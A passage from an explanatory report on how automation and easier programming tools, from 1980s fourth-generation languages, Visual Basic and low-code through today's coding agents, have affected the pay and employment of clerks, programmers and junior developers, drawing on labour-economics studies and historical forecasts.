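| Employment, 1980 | 1.62m | 0.54m |
| Employment, 2018 | 1.11m | 1.48m |
| Change in employment | −32% | +175% |
| Hourly pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Hourly pay, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |
| Change in pay | +39% | −13% |

Autor and Thompson's figures for all occupations imply that average pay rose by about a quarter over the same 38 years, so the 39 per cent rise for accounting clerks was a gain of only about 11 per cent relative to the average. Inventory clerks' pay fell by about 30 per cent relative to the average.

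Two occupations chosen to illustrate a theory can't test it, so Autor and Thompson examined 303 occupations covering nearly all civilian employment in the United States. They took descriptions of each job's tasks from official handbooks of 1977 and 2018. They measured expertise by how rare and specialised the words in each description were, reasoning that the handbooks use a term like "conduit" only where plainer words would take much longer. They then used a language model's numerical representations of meaning to match tasks across the two handbooks and identify those each job had lost, kept or gained.

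Finally, they compared changes in expertise with changes in pay and employment, allowing for the number of tasks in each job and for 12 broad groups of occupations. A rise of one standard deviation in a job's expertise went with an 18 per cent rise in pay. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with a fall of about 5 per cent in employment. By contrast, jobs that gained tasks tended to gain both pay and workers. The expertise results are in the direction the theory predicts, and they would be hard to explain if automation only reduced the demand for labour.

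The results for pay are more secure than those for employment. In a further test, Autor and Thompson used the routine tasks that each job contained in 1977 to predict where automation would raise or lower the expertise needed. The predictions worked for pay, but there was no clear effect on employment until they dropped four occupations with extreme losses, among them telephone operators and textile machine operators. They dropped these because the theory assumes that people always keep some of a job's tasks, and machines had taken over nearly all of those jobs. But a forecaster can't know in advance which jobs will be such exceptions. Changes in expertise alone also explain only about 2 per cent of the variation in employment growth between occupations.

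There are also other possible explanations for what happened to the two kinds of clerk. If firms let their least skilled and worst paid bookkeepers go, average pay rises even if nobody gets a raise. Autor and Thompson think both this and higher pay for the same workers played a part, but they could not confidently separate the two effects. The number of inventory clerks may have grown because online shopping needed more warehouses. Amazon, which pioneered the stock systems, became the second-largest private employer in the country.

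Even so, the theory accounts for which kinds of tasks a job loses, which a simple count of lost tasks doesn't. Harford makes a similar comparison in the BBC article. He contrasts the spreadsheet, which removed the most boring parts of a demanding job, with an earpiece that tells warehouse workers which item to pick up next, which removed the last interesting part of a menial job.

### When higher productivity creates jobs

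Autor and Thompson assume that when workers become more productive, customers buy enough extra output to keep them busy. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks could instead have fallen because businesses already had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Which explanation is right depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent.

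Suppose that labour is the only cost of a service, that wages stay the same and that competition forces firms to pass on any savings. If each worker produces *a* times as much as before, then:

- the price falls to 1/*a* of its old level
- with an elasticity of *e*, customers buy *a*ᵉ times as much
- each worker now produces *a* times as much, so the number of workers needed changes by a factor of *a*ᵉ ÷ *a* = *a*ᵉ⁻¹

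Employment therefore rises if *e* is above 1, falls if it is below 1 and stays the same if it is 1. If productivity rises by 50 per cent (*a* = 1.5), employment rises by 22 per cent when the elasticity is 1.5 (1.5^0.5 ≈ 1.22) and falls by 18 per cent when it is 0.5 (1.5^−0.5 ≈ 0.82).

This may be why clerks and accountants fared so differently. A business needs to record each sale only once, however cheap recording becomes, so the elasticity for basic bookkeeping is probably well below 1. Financial analysis has no such limit. Evans gives the example of a discounted cash flow, a calculation of what a company is worth today based on the money it should earn in future. If one takes 30 seconds instead of a week, people will do a lot more of them. They will also do kinds of analysis that nobody would have paid for before, which a formula based on the old service leaves out.

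Most services have other costs besides labour, which makes it harder for employment to rise. Suppose wages are only half the cost of a service and the rest, such as rent and equipment, stays the same for each unit sold. A 50 per cent rise in productivity then cuts the price by 17 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if wages were the only cost. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment falls by 12 per cent instead of rising by 22 per cent. If wages are a share *s* of the total cost, a small rise in productivity increases employment only if the elasticity is above 1/*s*. When wages are half the cost, that threshold is 2, and for a productivity rise as large as 50 per cent it is about 2.2. It is higher still if firms keep some of the savings as profit or have to pay for the new technology.

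Both explanations fit a fall in the number of accounting clerks, but they differ on pay. If firms simply needed less bookkeeping, clerks' pay should have grown more slowly than other workers' pay, but it grew slightly faster. That favours the expertise explanation, although the same thing could have happened if the lowest-paid clerks left. Both explanations may also be true, with firms needing little extra bookkeeping and the remaining clerks doing harder work.

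### What this implies for junior and senior developers

Autor and Thompson apply their theory to software engineers who use coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot. For a senior engineer, boilerplate code, looking up syntax and routine debugging are the easy parts of the job. When AI does them, the engineer has more time for design and difficult problems, and pay should rise. The theory also implies that employment of senior engineers will fall relative to other jobs, as it did for accounting clerks.

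Writing code that works is the part of a junior engineer's job that takes expertise, and AI now does it faster and more cheaply. Autor and Thompson therefore expect pay for beginners to fall. They think employment might rise, as the field opens to people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills. These newcomers would resemble the payroll clerk who directs a coding agent, except that building software would be their job.

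The demand account leads to different predictions. If AI makes all developers 50 per cent more productive and their pay is the only cost, junior and senior employment should rise or fall together, depending on how much more software customers buy when it gets cheaper. But suppose AI helps only with juniors' work, making them 50 per cent more productive, and each piece of software needs as much senior time as before. If juniors' pay is a quarter of the total cost, software becomes only 8 per cent cheaper. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 14 per cent more of it, so firms need 14 per cent more senior developers but 24 per cent fewer juniors. Junior employment would rise after a small improvement in juniors' productivity only if the elasticity were above 4.

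| Account | Junior developers | Senior developers |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Pay falls, employment may rise | Pay rises, employment falls relative to other jobs |
| Demand: all 50% more productive, *e* = 1.5 | Employment rises 22% | Employment rises 22% |
| Demand: all 50% more productive, *e* = 0.5 | Employment falls 18% | Employment falls 18% |
| Demand: only juniors 50% more productive, *e* = 1.5 | Employment falls 24% | Employment rises 14% |

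The directions of change are more useful than the percentages, which are only illustrations because the costs and elasticities are invented and wages would not really stay fixed. If junior jobs disappear while senior jobs increase, that would fit the last row of the table and count against the expertise account, at least in its simple form. Employment among young developers since coding assistants appeared is therefore a good test of the two accounts.

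Fewer junior jobs would also reduce the supply of senior developers, a problem that neither account includes. If every firm relies on others to train beginners, that supply eventually runs out. Autor and Thompson expect other kinds of training to fill the gap, as apprenticeships do in the skilled trades and residencies do in medicine, though some training is unpaid and some requires trainees to pay.

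## Did Visual Basic and low-code tools reduce the need for programmers?

Employment totals don't show that Visual Basic and low-code tools reduced the need for programmers. The profession in the United States grew roughly tenfold as fourth-generation languages, spreadsheets, Visual Basic and low-code tools came into use, from about 180,000 full-time programmers in 1973 to about 1.8 million programmers and software developers by 2025. The totals can't show whether it would have grown even more without these tools.

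Most forecasters of the early 1980s expected the new tools to relieve a shortage of programmers, and most later forecasts about low-code are too vague to judge. So there is little evidence for the common claim that experts predicted the end of programming in every wave and were wrong each time.

### How many programmers there were

The 1973 figure comes from *Enumerating full-time programmers*, which combined the 1970 census with government wage surveys. Its estimate was well below earlier ones, and it suggested that colleges ask whether job prospects justified so many programming courses, though in hindsight they did.

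The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,687,890 software developers in May 2025 (reproduced in Office Blues' *Software Developers*) and 109,870 computer programmers in May 2024 (reproduced in Salary by Occupation's *Computer and Mathematical Occupations*). Official statistics treat these as two occupations. Roughly, computer programmers write and test code to somebody else's design, while software developers also do the design.

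"Programmer" was once the usual name for everyone in the profession. The number of people with that title peaked around 2000 and is now lower than the 1973 estimate. Employment trends for programmers and software developers are expected to keep diverging. According to the official projections reproduced in Wagedex's *Software Developers*, the number of computer programmers will fall by 7.3 per cent between 2025 and 2035. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 10 per cent growth for software developers and testers together.

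Counting only computer programmers could make it look as if new tools had destroyed the profession. Some of the growth in software developers, however, comes from renamed jobs, so the two occupations are best counted together. Their combined employment has grown by about 4.5 per cent a year since 1973, and their share of American workers has risen from about 0.2 per cent to more than 1 per cent.

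Comparisons over such a long period are rough. *Computer Manpower*, an older report on the supply of computer specialists, warned that the data needed so much interpretation that every analysis was "open to question". In 1973, for example, analysts who designed systems and left the coding to others did not count as programmers, but many people who do similar work now probably count as developers. But even if the comparable number in 1973 was twice as large, the profession has grown fivefold.

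There is also no sign of a surplus of programmers in their pay. Software developers earned an average of $148,100 in May 2025, according to figures reproduced in Office Blues. That is 2.1 times the national average of $69,770 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

### What forecasters expected in the 1980s

Companies in the early 1980s could not hire enough programmers. *'Programming' by End Users* (1981), an issue of the trade newsletter EDP Analyzer, describes users waiting months or years for new systems while the shortage of specialists pushed up salaries and staff turnover. The newsletter proposes making professionals more productive and turning other employees into part-time programmers. It predicts that end-user programming will spread because it promises "just too many benefits not to catch on". *End Users as Application Developers* (1979)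 made a similar case and added that the approach eliminated the "programmer middle man".

In their master's thesis, *A Productivity Analysis of Nonprocedural Languages*, Corcoran and Macmillan (1982) repeated a deliberately absurd calculation that the growth of computing would soon require about 24 million programmers, equal to the population of California. They called this clearly impossible and concluded that people who weren't programmers would have to do the simpler jobs themselves.

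James Martin, whose numbering of language generations gave 4GLs their name, published *Application Development Without Programmers* in 1982. *Fourth Generation Programming Languages* (Jacobson, 1986) cites the book for the claim that developing applications without professional programmers was becoming "a vigorous trend in computing", which is much milder than the forecast its title seems to make, that the profession would disappear. In 1985 Martin wrote that the productivity of application development had to rise a hundredfold in ten years, and that this could not happen with languages like COBOL and Pascal. He said 4GLs typically made simple commercial work ten times more productive, but warned that some of these products were oversold.

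*The Future of Programming* (Wasserman and Gutz, 1982) predicted that by the end of the century, cheap packaged software for small computers would replace much of companies' custom software, and programmers would assemble systems from ready-made components. In the early 21st century, user programming would become very common, and programmers would describe what a program should do without spelling out the steps. Wasserman and Gutz also expected the application programmer's job to become "increasingly analysis-oriented", which is close to what happened as programmers came to be called developers. They forecast more work for the profession as well as different work, because they thought developers would be able to take on many kinds of application that had been out of reach.

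*The Management of End User Computing* (Rockart and Flannery, 1981) reports an estimate by Bob Benjamin of Xerox that end users would be using 75 per cent of the company's computing facility by the end of the decade. Rockart and Flannery thought this at least roughly right, since end users' share was already between 20 and 40 per cent in companies like Xerox and its growth was accelerating. But Benjamin was forecasting machine time, and a manager who runs a large report every morning uses a lot of machine time without writing any code. Rockart and Flannery estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of end users did no programming at all.

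### What Gartner expected of low-code

The best-known forecast from Visual Basic's years, of 55 million end-user programmers in the United States, predicted who would write programs but gave little indication of the demand for professionals. There are more forecasts about low-code, and most of the widely quoted ones come from Gartner, a market research firm. ADTmag's *Application Development Research Predicts Low-Code Tooling Takeover* (2019) reported that Gartner expected low-code to account for most application development by 2024. In June 2021, Gartner (2021) forecast that people who were not technology professionals would build 80 per cent of technology products and services by 2024. That November, Gartner (2021) forecast that 70 per cent of organisations' new applications would use low-code or no-code technologies by 2025, up from less than 25 per cent in 2020.

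These forecasts give exact percentages and dates, but their terms are unclear. An application arguably "uses" low-code even if a professional team made only one form with a low-code tool and wrote the rest by hand. The 80 per cent forecast was probably already true when Gartner made it if "technology product" includes every spreadsheet that somebody shares with a colleague, but it was surely wrong if the term means something like a phone or an accounting package.

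Another forecast has the same problem, as Gartner's own figures show. *Future of Work Trends*, a page from the low-code vendor Quickbase, quotes Gartner as saying that large enterprises would have at least four active "citizen developers" for every professional developer by 2023. Techzine's *Citizen developers to outnumber professionals coders by 4 to 1* explains that the term covers anyone outside the IT department who writes even a script. Gartner (2021) reported that 41 per cent of employees outside IT built or customised data or technology solutions. If all of them count, a company already had four citizen developers per professional unless it employed more than one professional developer for every ten people outside IT, which very few companies do. The forecast could only fail if "active" meant something stricter, and the quoted wording doesn't define the term.

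Gartner's revenue forecasts are easier to check. In its February 2021 release, Gartner forecast low-code revenue of $13.82 billion for that year, which was right to within 0.1 per cent when the same categories are counted. In December 2022, Gartner (2022) gave 2021 revenue as $18.50 billion, but that total includes $4.68 billion of software for connecting other software, which the forecast left out. Gartner was forecasting less than a year ahead, and its errors in the separate categories cancelled out.

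The table shows scores for the forecasts from both periods. "Too vague" means that a reasonable person could call the forecast either right or wrong, or that nobody outside the companies involved could check it.

| Who and when | Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *End Users as Application Developers*, 1979 | Users who build their own applications eliminate the "programmer middle man" | Most users went to a colleague who could program | Miss |
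| EDP Analyzer, 1981 | End-user programming will catch on | It did, above all in spreadsheets | Hit |
| Benjamin, 1981, in Rockart and Flannery | End users will use 75% of Xerox's computing facility by 1990 | Depends on whether personal computers count as part of the facility | Too vague |
| Martin, 1982, in Jacobson | Development without professional programmers is a vigorous trend | The trend continued, alongside growth in professional jobs | Hit |
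| Wasserman and Gutz, 1982 | Packaged software for small computers replaces much custom software by 2000 | It did | Hit |
| Wasserman and Gutz, 1982 | Programmers assemble systems from components by 2000 | Thousands of components were on sale by 1998, though programmers still wrote much by hand | Hit |
| Wasserman and Gutz, 1982 | User programming is very common in the early 21st century | 41% of staff outside IT built or customised something by 2021 | Hit |
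| Wasserman and Gutz, 1982 | Programmers specify results, not steps, in the early 21st century | Coding agents allow this, using ordinary language and not the formal kind expected | Hit |
| Corcoran and Macmillan, 1982 | The need for programmers will soon equal California's population | The US had about 1.8 million by 2025 | Miss |
| Martin, 1985, in Jacobson | Productivity must rise a hundredfold in ten years | States a need, not an outcome | Too vague |
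| Gartner, 2019, in ADTmag | Low-code accounts for most application development by 2024 | No agreed way to measure development | Too vague |
| Gartner, in Quickbase | Four active citizen developers per professional at large enterprises by 2023 | Probably true already on a loose definition | Too vague |
| Gartner, February 2021 | Low-code revenue of $13.8bn in 2021 | $13.8bn in the same categories | Hit |
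| Gartner, February 2021 | Half of new low-code clients come from outside IT by the end of 2025 | Only vendors' sales records could show it | Too vague |
| Gartner, June 2021 | Non-professionals build 80% of technology products and services by 2024 | True or false depending on what counts as a product | Too vague |
| Gartner, November 2021 | 70% of new applications use low-code or no-code by 2025 | "Use" could mean one form or the whole program | Too vague |
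| Gartner, December 2022 | People outside IT are at least 80% of low-code users by 2026 | No independent count of users | Too vague |

Of the 17 forecasts, seven were right, two were wrong and eight were too vague to judge. These are forecasts that people remembered or publicised, not a random sample, so the share that were right isn't a base rate. None of the 17 was a prediction that the number of professional programmers would fall by a given date. We therefore can't use them to work out how often such predictions fail, and it is a mistake to dismiss a forecast of job losses from AI by saying that people have always predicted them. The forecasters who did well predicted that more people would program, which turned out to be compatible with more jobs for professionals.

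### What happened to Visual Basic

By one often-repeated estimate, about 3.5 million people worldwide were programming in Visual Basic at its peak in the late 1990s. The estimate doesn't separate professional programmers from other users, so it can't show how far Visual Basic let companies manage without professionals.

The market in ready-made components helps show how the work was divided between specialist programmers and the people who used Visual Basic. If the payroll clerk wants a calendar on the form for choosing the pay date, drawing one in Windows and making it respond to clicks is hard, but a specialist at another company has already done it, probably in C++. The clerk's employer buys the component, and the clerk drags it onto the form. ADTmag's late-1998 article *Are 4GLs history?* cites Microsoft's count of 4,800 commercial components for its family of programming tools, which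 included Visual Basic. The clerk no longer needs a Windows programmer in the building, but still depends on one who serves thousands of other customers too. Visual Basic therefore reduced the need for this kind of skill in each application. It also made many more applications worth writing, which helped pay the specialists.

In 2002 Microsoft replaced Visual Basic with Visual Basic .NET, which looked similar but could not run most existing programs without changes. In the old version, the clerk could display the result with

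`lblPay = pay`

because assigning a value to a label changed the text it displayed. The new version required

`lblPay.Text = pay`

A conversion tool dealt with simple differences like this one, but programmers had to fix the rest by hand. In a large application that could take more time than the owners were willing to pay for, and many left their programs as they were.

Microsoft stopped supporting the old development software in 2008. It kept supplying the files that finished programs need to run, so a payroll program from 1999 may still work. But when the overtime rules change, somebody has to find the old development software and understand the code, or rewrite the program, and the clerk who wrote it may have left years ago. This is work for a professional, and it wouldn't exist if the clerk had kept using a calculator.

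Fourth-generation languages (4GLs) had already lost much of their market by then. Shares in Forté, a leading vendor, fell from almost $80 in late 1995 to about $5 in November 1998. According to ADTmag, customers disliked being tied to one company's product, and programmers didn't want to spend time on a language that few other employers used. Meanwhile, conventional languages such as Java and C++ had acquired better tools, which offered similar productivity gains without those drawbacks. So some of the benefit of 4GLs went to professional programmers. One vendor's executive blamed poor sales partly on a shortage of programmers, whether in COBOL, C or Java, even though 4GLs were meant to reduce the need for them.

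### Who builds with low-code

Low-code has kept growing. Excluding software that connects other software, Gartner put revenue at $13.8 billion in 2021 and forecast $20.2 billion for 2023, an increase of 46 per cent. Estimates of the market's size vary between firms. IDC (2023), another market research firm, forecast growth of 17.8 per cent a year for five years, reaching $21.0 billion in 2026. That implies about $9.3 billion in 2021, half of Gartner's total with the connecting software included.

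It is also hard to tell from revenue who is building the programs. Gartner estimated that 60 per cent of low-code users in 2021 worked outside IT departments and 40 per cent were IT staff. IDC describes both groups as customers. It says the tools let professional developers skip parts of their work and let people without technical training create their own programs.

Even if the share of low-code users outside IT rose from 60 to 80 per cent, as forecast, that would not imply that anybody had replaced a professional. Suppose a company has 60 low-code users outside IT and 40 inside it. If the number outside grows to 160 and all 40 in IT stay, the outside share reaches 80 per cent. The share would also reach 80 per cent if the number outside stayed at 60 and the company dismissed 25 of the 40 in IT.

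IT departments also keep the work that forms and templates don't cover. Gartner notes that setting up complex tools often involves no code but still takes specialist skills. For example, a low-code application for approving expenses has to look up each employee's manager and send approved claims to the payroll system. Somebody has to decide which data the application can read and which it can change. Somebody also has to notice if the payroll system's format changes, before claims go missing. *Bottom-Up Enterprise Information Systems* argues that when departments acquire and run their own systems, central IT has to guide them on how to do both.

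End users had met the same problem in the 1980s. EDP Analyzer (1983) describes a team that had built several small systems for its own department and then attempted a larger one, for analysing accounts. Easier tools had taken care of the coding, which was the part of a programmer's job that users knew about. The team was surprised that the system also needed security features, and that auditors and the data-processing department had to inspect it because it might eventually produce customers' bills.

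### Backlogs and hidden demand

In the early 1980s a typical data-processing department, which ran a company's central computers and wrote its software, had a backlog of applications it had agreed to write but not started. At a company that Rockart and Flannery call Apex, users waited at least eight months for the COBOL programmers to start work. Design and programming might then take years, by which time the users' needs would probably have changed. In an example from Corcoran and Macmillan, a manager who needs a marketing report for the next day's board meeting learns that the department can schedule it in two years.

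A list like that protects programmers' jobs, since a department can become much more productive before it runs out of work. It also understates demand, because few people bother to request a program that they won't get for two years. To find this unrequested demand, Alloway and Quillard, in *User Managers' Systems Needs* (1983), asked more than 500 managers which systems they had and which they needed. They found an "overwhelming level" of demand for new systems, and a shift in the kinds that managers wanted.

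Hidden demand can keep programmers busy even after a new tool speeds up their work. A hypothetical department finishes 50 applications a year, receives 50 new requests a year and has 100 waiting, so the wait is two years. A new tool doubles its output to 100. If requests stay at 50, the list disappears after two years and half the programmers then have nothing to do. But if managers respond to shorter waits by submitting 100 requests a year, the list never shrinks and the department still needs all its programmers. Nobody can tell from the size of the original list which will happen.

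Much of what end users built was never on a data-processing department's list of work. EDP Analyzer's *Supporting End User Programming* (1981) describes it as work too specialised, too varied or "too trivial" for the department, such as a small file for keeping track of one's own tasks. Mouser, an electronics distributor, had one programmer and more than 800 programs, many of them short ones written by other employees. Mouser would never have hired a large programming staff, so the programs did not replace one. The newsletter reports hearing no supporter of end-user programming suggest that users take over the large, complex applications.

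Data-processing managers seem to have had much the same view. *User Developed Applications* (Rivard and Huff, 1984) studied ten large Canadian firms. Earlier writers had promised such managers that user-built applications would shrink their backlog and reduce maintenance. Senior managers at the ten firms did not name either benefit as a primary reason for calling the applications a success. The sample is small, and the managers may have gained these benefits without ranking them first. Still, if users had been taking over a large part of the data-processing department's work, a shorter backlog would have been hard to overlook.

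### New programmers under other titles

At Apex, end-user programming also created programming jobs. The company's main tool was APL, a compact mathematical language. One manager told Rockart and Flannery that people wrote their own programs when APL first arrived, but that each department eventually had a few people who were good at it, and the rest gradually stopped writing their own. Between 5 and 10 per cent of users belonged to these local groups. Several of these people said they spent more than 80 per cent of their time writing code, though they didn't see themselves as programmers and mostly thought documentation was not their job.

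Departments had a reason to keep it this way, because Apex limited the number of staff in data processing but let each department hire whoever it liked from its own budget. The organisation chart listed the departments' programmers as "financial analysts" or "market researchers". Official statistics presumably missed them too, so programming work may have grown even more during the 1980s than the official count of programmers did.

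### Maintenance

Maintenance limits how many jobs a faster way of writing programs can eliminate. In 1974, IBM Canada's programmers spent 70 per cent of their time maintaining existing programs. In a department of 100 programmers with the same division of labour, 70 would work on maintenance and 30 on new applications. If the department adopted a tool that helped only with new applications, and the tool gave the tenfold gain that Martin thought typical of 4GLs, three people could do the work of those 30, so the department could cut at most 27 jobs. If it kept all 30 people, they could write ten times as many new applications, which would also need maintenance.

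There is some evidence that tools also reduced maintenance itself. In 1974 IBM Canada set up an "information centre", with four analysts and a manager, to teach other employees to write their own queries and small programs. By 1981 it had eleven analysts and served more than 800 users, who accounted for a quarter of the company's computer use. The share of programmers' effort that went on maintenance had fallen to 32 per cent. If the number of programmers stayed the same, the time available for other work more than doubled. According to EDP Analyzer, the company put that time into major new applications with a high return. This is one company's account of its own success, and other changes could have reduced maintenance over those seven years. But it shows what a company with a long list of unwritten applications might do with the time it saves.

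Programs that end users wrote in a hurry could add to maintenance work. Staff at Apex often built a quick prototype in APL, intending to have professionals rewrite it in COBOL if it proved useful. But users were reluctant to pay for the same program twice or to give up control of it. A member of the support staff complained that "prototype" had become a name for "a quick and dirty system that ends up lasting years". One such program set the sales targets that salespeople's bonuses depended on, and the person who maintained it had never documented it.

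The largest maintenance job of the period came at the end of the 1990s, when programmers had to fix the many programs that stored years as two digits and would have confused 2000 with 1900. One executive told ADTmag in 1998 that customers were putting so much effort into this work that they were doing less new development. The programs had accumulated over decades, and tools for writing new ones faster could not remove the need to fix them.

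### Did easier programming create the jobs?

O'Reilly has a more optimistic explanation for the growth in programming jobs. The first programmers connected circuits by hand, and their successors flipped switches to enter binary code. Assembly language replaced the switches, and most programmers later moved from assembly to languages such as FORTRAN and COBOL. With Windows, software companies no longer had to write their own code for every printer and modem, and web tools later let people who couldn't program make their own sites. Each change ended programming as people then knew it, and the number of programmers soon grew.

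He gives two reasons. One is that lower prices increase demand for software enough to create jobs. The other is that new kinds of software become complicated once they succeed. Anyone could make a simple web page in the 1990s, but a popular website soon needed separate specialists for the pages visitors saw and the servers behind them. By the same reasoning, O'Reilly argues that if AI makes programmers 10 times as productive but creates 20 times as many worthwhile uses for programming, the world will need twice as many programmers.

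The arithmetic is right, but the 20 is an assumption, and the history can't supply it, because cheaper computers and later the internet were also raising the demand for programmers. The tenfold growth since 1973 is the product of two factors:

growth in programmers = growth from everything else × effect of easier programming

The employment figures are consistent with easier programming having either doubled or halved the number of programmers. It doubled the number if cheaper computers and the internet would have multiplied it by five on their own, and halved it if they would have multiplied it by 20.

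*Want to be a programmer?*, a New Zealand newspaper article from August 1983, gives a small example of both factors. In it, a computing expert, Dr Boswell, advised young people not to rely on programming skills alone, because organisations were adopting packaged systems to avoid the expense of employing programmers. Twenty-six local authorities shared one such package. But the number of New Zealand firms listed as owning computers had risen from 120 to 600 in two years, and the number of people who described themselves as working in computing had tripled since 1971. Total employment grew because so many more organisations had computers, though Boswell may well have been right that packages reduced the number of programmers each one needed.

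O'Reilly accepts that employment rises with productivity only until people have as much of the product as they want, but he thinks software is still far from that point. The backlogs of the 1980s suggest that this was true then. To isolate the tools' effect on programmers' employment, someone would have to compare companies that adopted them with similar companies that did not, over the same years. The case studies from the period don't allow this comparison, because they describe enthusiastic adopters and measure the time saved, but don't report how many programmers a comparable company employed.

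## What have coding agents done to software jobs so far?

Developers who use coding agents write considerably more code, but there is no clear sign yet that agents have reduced the total number of software jobs. Beginners have lost out the most, because companies now hire fewer of them. That decline started before agents were common, so coding assistants, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may each explain part of it.

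If coding agents affect jobs the way earlier tools did, total employment should hold steady or rise, routine jobs should become scarcer, and the experts who remain should earn more. The evidence up to late 2026 fits the predictions about total employment and routine jobs fairly well, but shows little sign of higher pay for experts. Much of this evidence would also fit the early stages of a departure from the earlier pattern.

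### More code, but little more finished software

The most direct evidence on agents comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose software shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. The records cover code changes, assigned tasks, meetings and AI tool use for about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

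The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared the change at each firm after it adopted a tool with the change over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted one. For example, if code output rose by 35 per cent at the adopters and by 5 per cent at the others, they would attribute the difference of 30 percentage points to the tool. They assume that both groups would have changed similarly without the tools.

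The table gives the results. A commit is a saved change to the code, and a pull request is a larger set of changes that an engineer submits for colleagues to approve.

| Measure | Effect of coding assistants | Effect of coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not statistically significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not statistically significant | +23% |
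| Finished tasks and projects | Small rise, not statistically significant | Small rise, not statistically significant |

For agents, the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent in the number of tasks finished. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer and found no change in the average, which suggests that bigger tasks were not hiding a rise in output.

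They trace the missing output to code review. Before new code goes into a product, another engineer usually has to read and approve it. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and more of the submitted changes needed revision.

A made-up example shows how longer reviews can cancel most of the gain from faster coding. Suppose a change takes six hours to write and two to review, and an agent makes the writing 30 per cent faster. Writing now takes 4.6 hours. If the review takes three hours instead of two, perhaps because nobody on the team fully understands the new code, the total falls only from 8 hours to 7.6. The team finishes about 5 per cent more work, well within the range that Chen and Stratton's estimates allow.

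Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same pattern with much larger numbers. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised the number of commits by 180 per cent, but the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent and the number of releases (versions that users can install) by 30 per cent.

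A 30 per cent rise in releases is still more than Chen and Stratton's upper limit of 12 per cent for finished work. But Demirer and colleagues looked at individuals who used the tools, while Chen and Stratton averaged over everyone at a firm that had adopted them, including people who hardly used them. A developer working alone may also be able to release a program without waiting for approval.

Review seems to be limiting the effect of agents much as maintenance limited that of fourth-generation languages.

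### Employment at firms that adopted AI tools

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment either. Their estimate of the effect on total employment at firms that adopted agents is close to zero and rules out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent. The estimate for engineers is less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8 per cent, so their data are compatible with a cut of one engineer in ten.

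A study of hiring found a larger effect. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, examined 5,414 multinational firms that employ 38 per cent of programmers in the United States. They used GitHub's records of which firms had bought its coding assistant, Copilot, and matched them with employment histories drawn mainly from LinkedIn, from January 2021 to June 2025. (Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft owns GitHub.)

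Raymond and Dillon first show that a simple comparison between firms that bought Copilot and those that didn't can be misleading. The buyers had hired heavily in 2021 and slowed down sharply in 2022, before Copilot was on sale to companies. Relative to other firms, their technical hiring fell by 10.1 per cent after the release of ChatGPT, but their technical workforce grew by 6.7 per cent. Someone could cite the first figure as evidence that AI destroys jobs and the second as evidence that it creates them, but both mostly reflect the hiring boom of 2021.

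To avoid this, they used the dates of contract reviews. Each firm already had a paid contract with GitHub to store its code, and had set the review date before the company version of Copilot existed. Buying Copilot was easier at a review, because the lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers were already meeting. The date therefore affected when a firm bought Copilot, but there was no obvious reason for it to affect hiring in any other way.

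A year after their reviews, firms were 19 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and they hired 7.6 per cent fewer technical workers a month. If the whole fall came from the fifth or so of firms that bought Copilot because of the review, hiring at those firms must have fallen by much more than the average:

0.079 ÷ 0.193 = 0.41 on a logarithmic scale, or a fall of about 34 per cent

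With quarterly data the fall is 29 per cent, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 61 per cent to a rise of 9 per cent. The average fall of 7.6 per cent is more reliable, and two checks support it. Contract reviews held before Copilot went on sale had no effect on technical hiring, and later reviews had no effect on the hiring of accountants.

The fall was largest for beginners in jobs that consist mostly of coding. Firms that bought Copilot because of a review hired about 40 per cent fewer junior software engineers, but they did not hire fewer beginners for technical jobs with less coding, such as running servers. They did not hire noticeably fewer experienced software engineers either, but they became choosier. After a review, the experienced engineers they hired were on average 1.3 years further past their first degree and were more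 likely to have a postgraduate degree.

The total number of technical workers did not change detectably, as one would expect after only a year. The average firm in the study had 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month, or about 212 a year. If it cut hiring by 34 per cent and people left at the usual rate, it would have about 72 fewer technical workers after a year, a reduction of 9 per cent. For a reduction of 13.8 per cent, the smallest that Chen and Stratton can rule out, it would have to cut hiring by more than half. The two studies are therefore compatible, even though one found no effect on employment and the other found a large effect on hiring.

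Copilot can't explain the whole slump in technical hiring. Average hiring at the 5,414 firms fell by 29 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10 and 51 per cent of the fall to Copilot, depending on how many firms their estimates apply to. On even the highest estimate, about half of the fall had other causes, such as higher interest rates and the correction of over-hiring during the pandemic. The study also ends before most large firms had agents, and in those years Copilot mainly completed code and answered questions.

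### Young workers in AI-exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence on beginners. It uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, for firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms employed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. The researchers ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and divided them into five groups.

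Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15 per cent lower in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

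The 19 per cent is a relative figure, and nearly half of the gap comes from growth in other jobs. The gap arose through hiring rather than dismissals, as young workers in the most exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before. Total employment at the firms grew by about 6 per cent, and by 4 per cent in the most exposed group.

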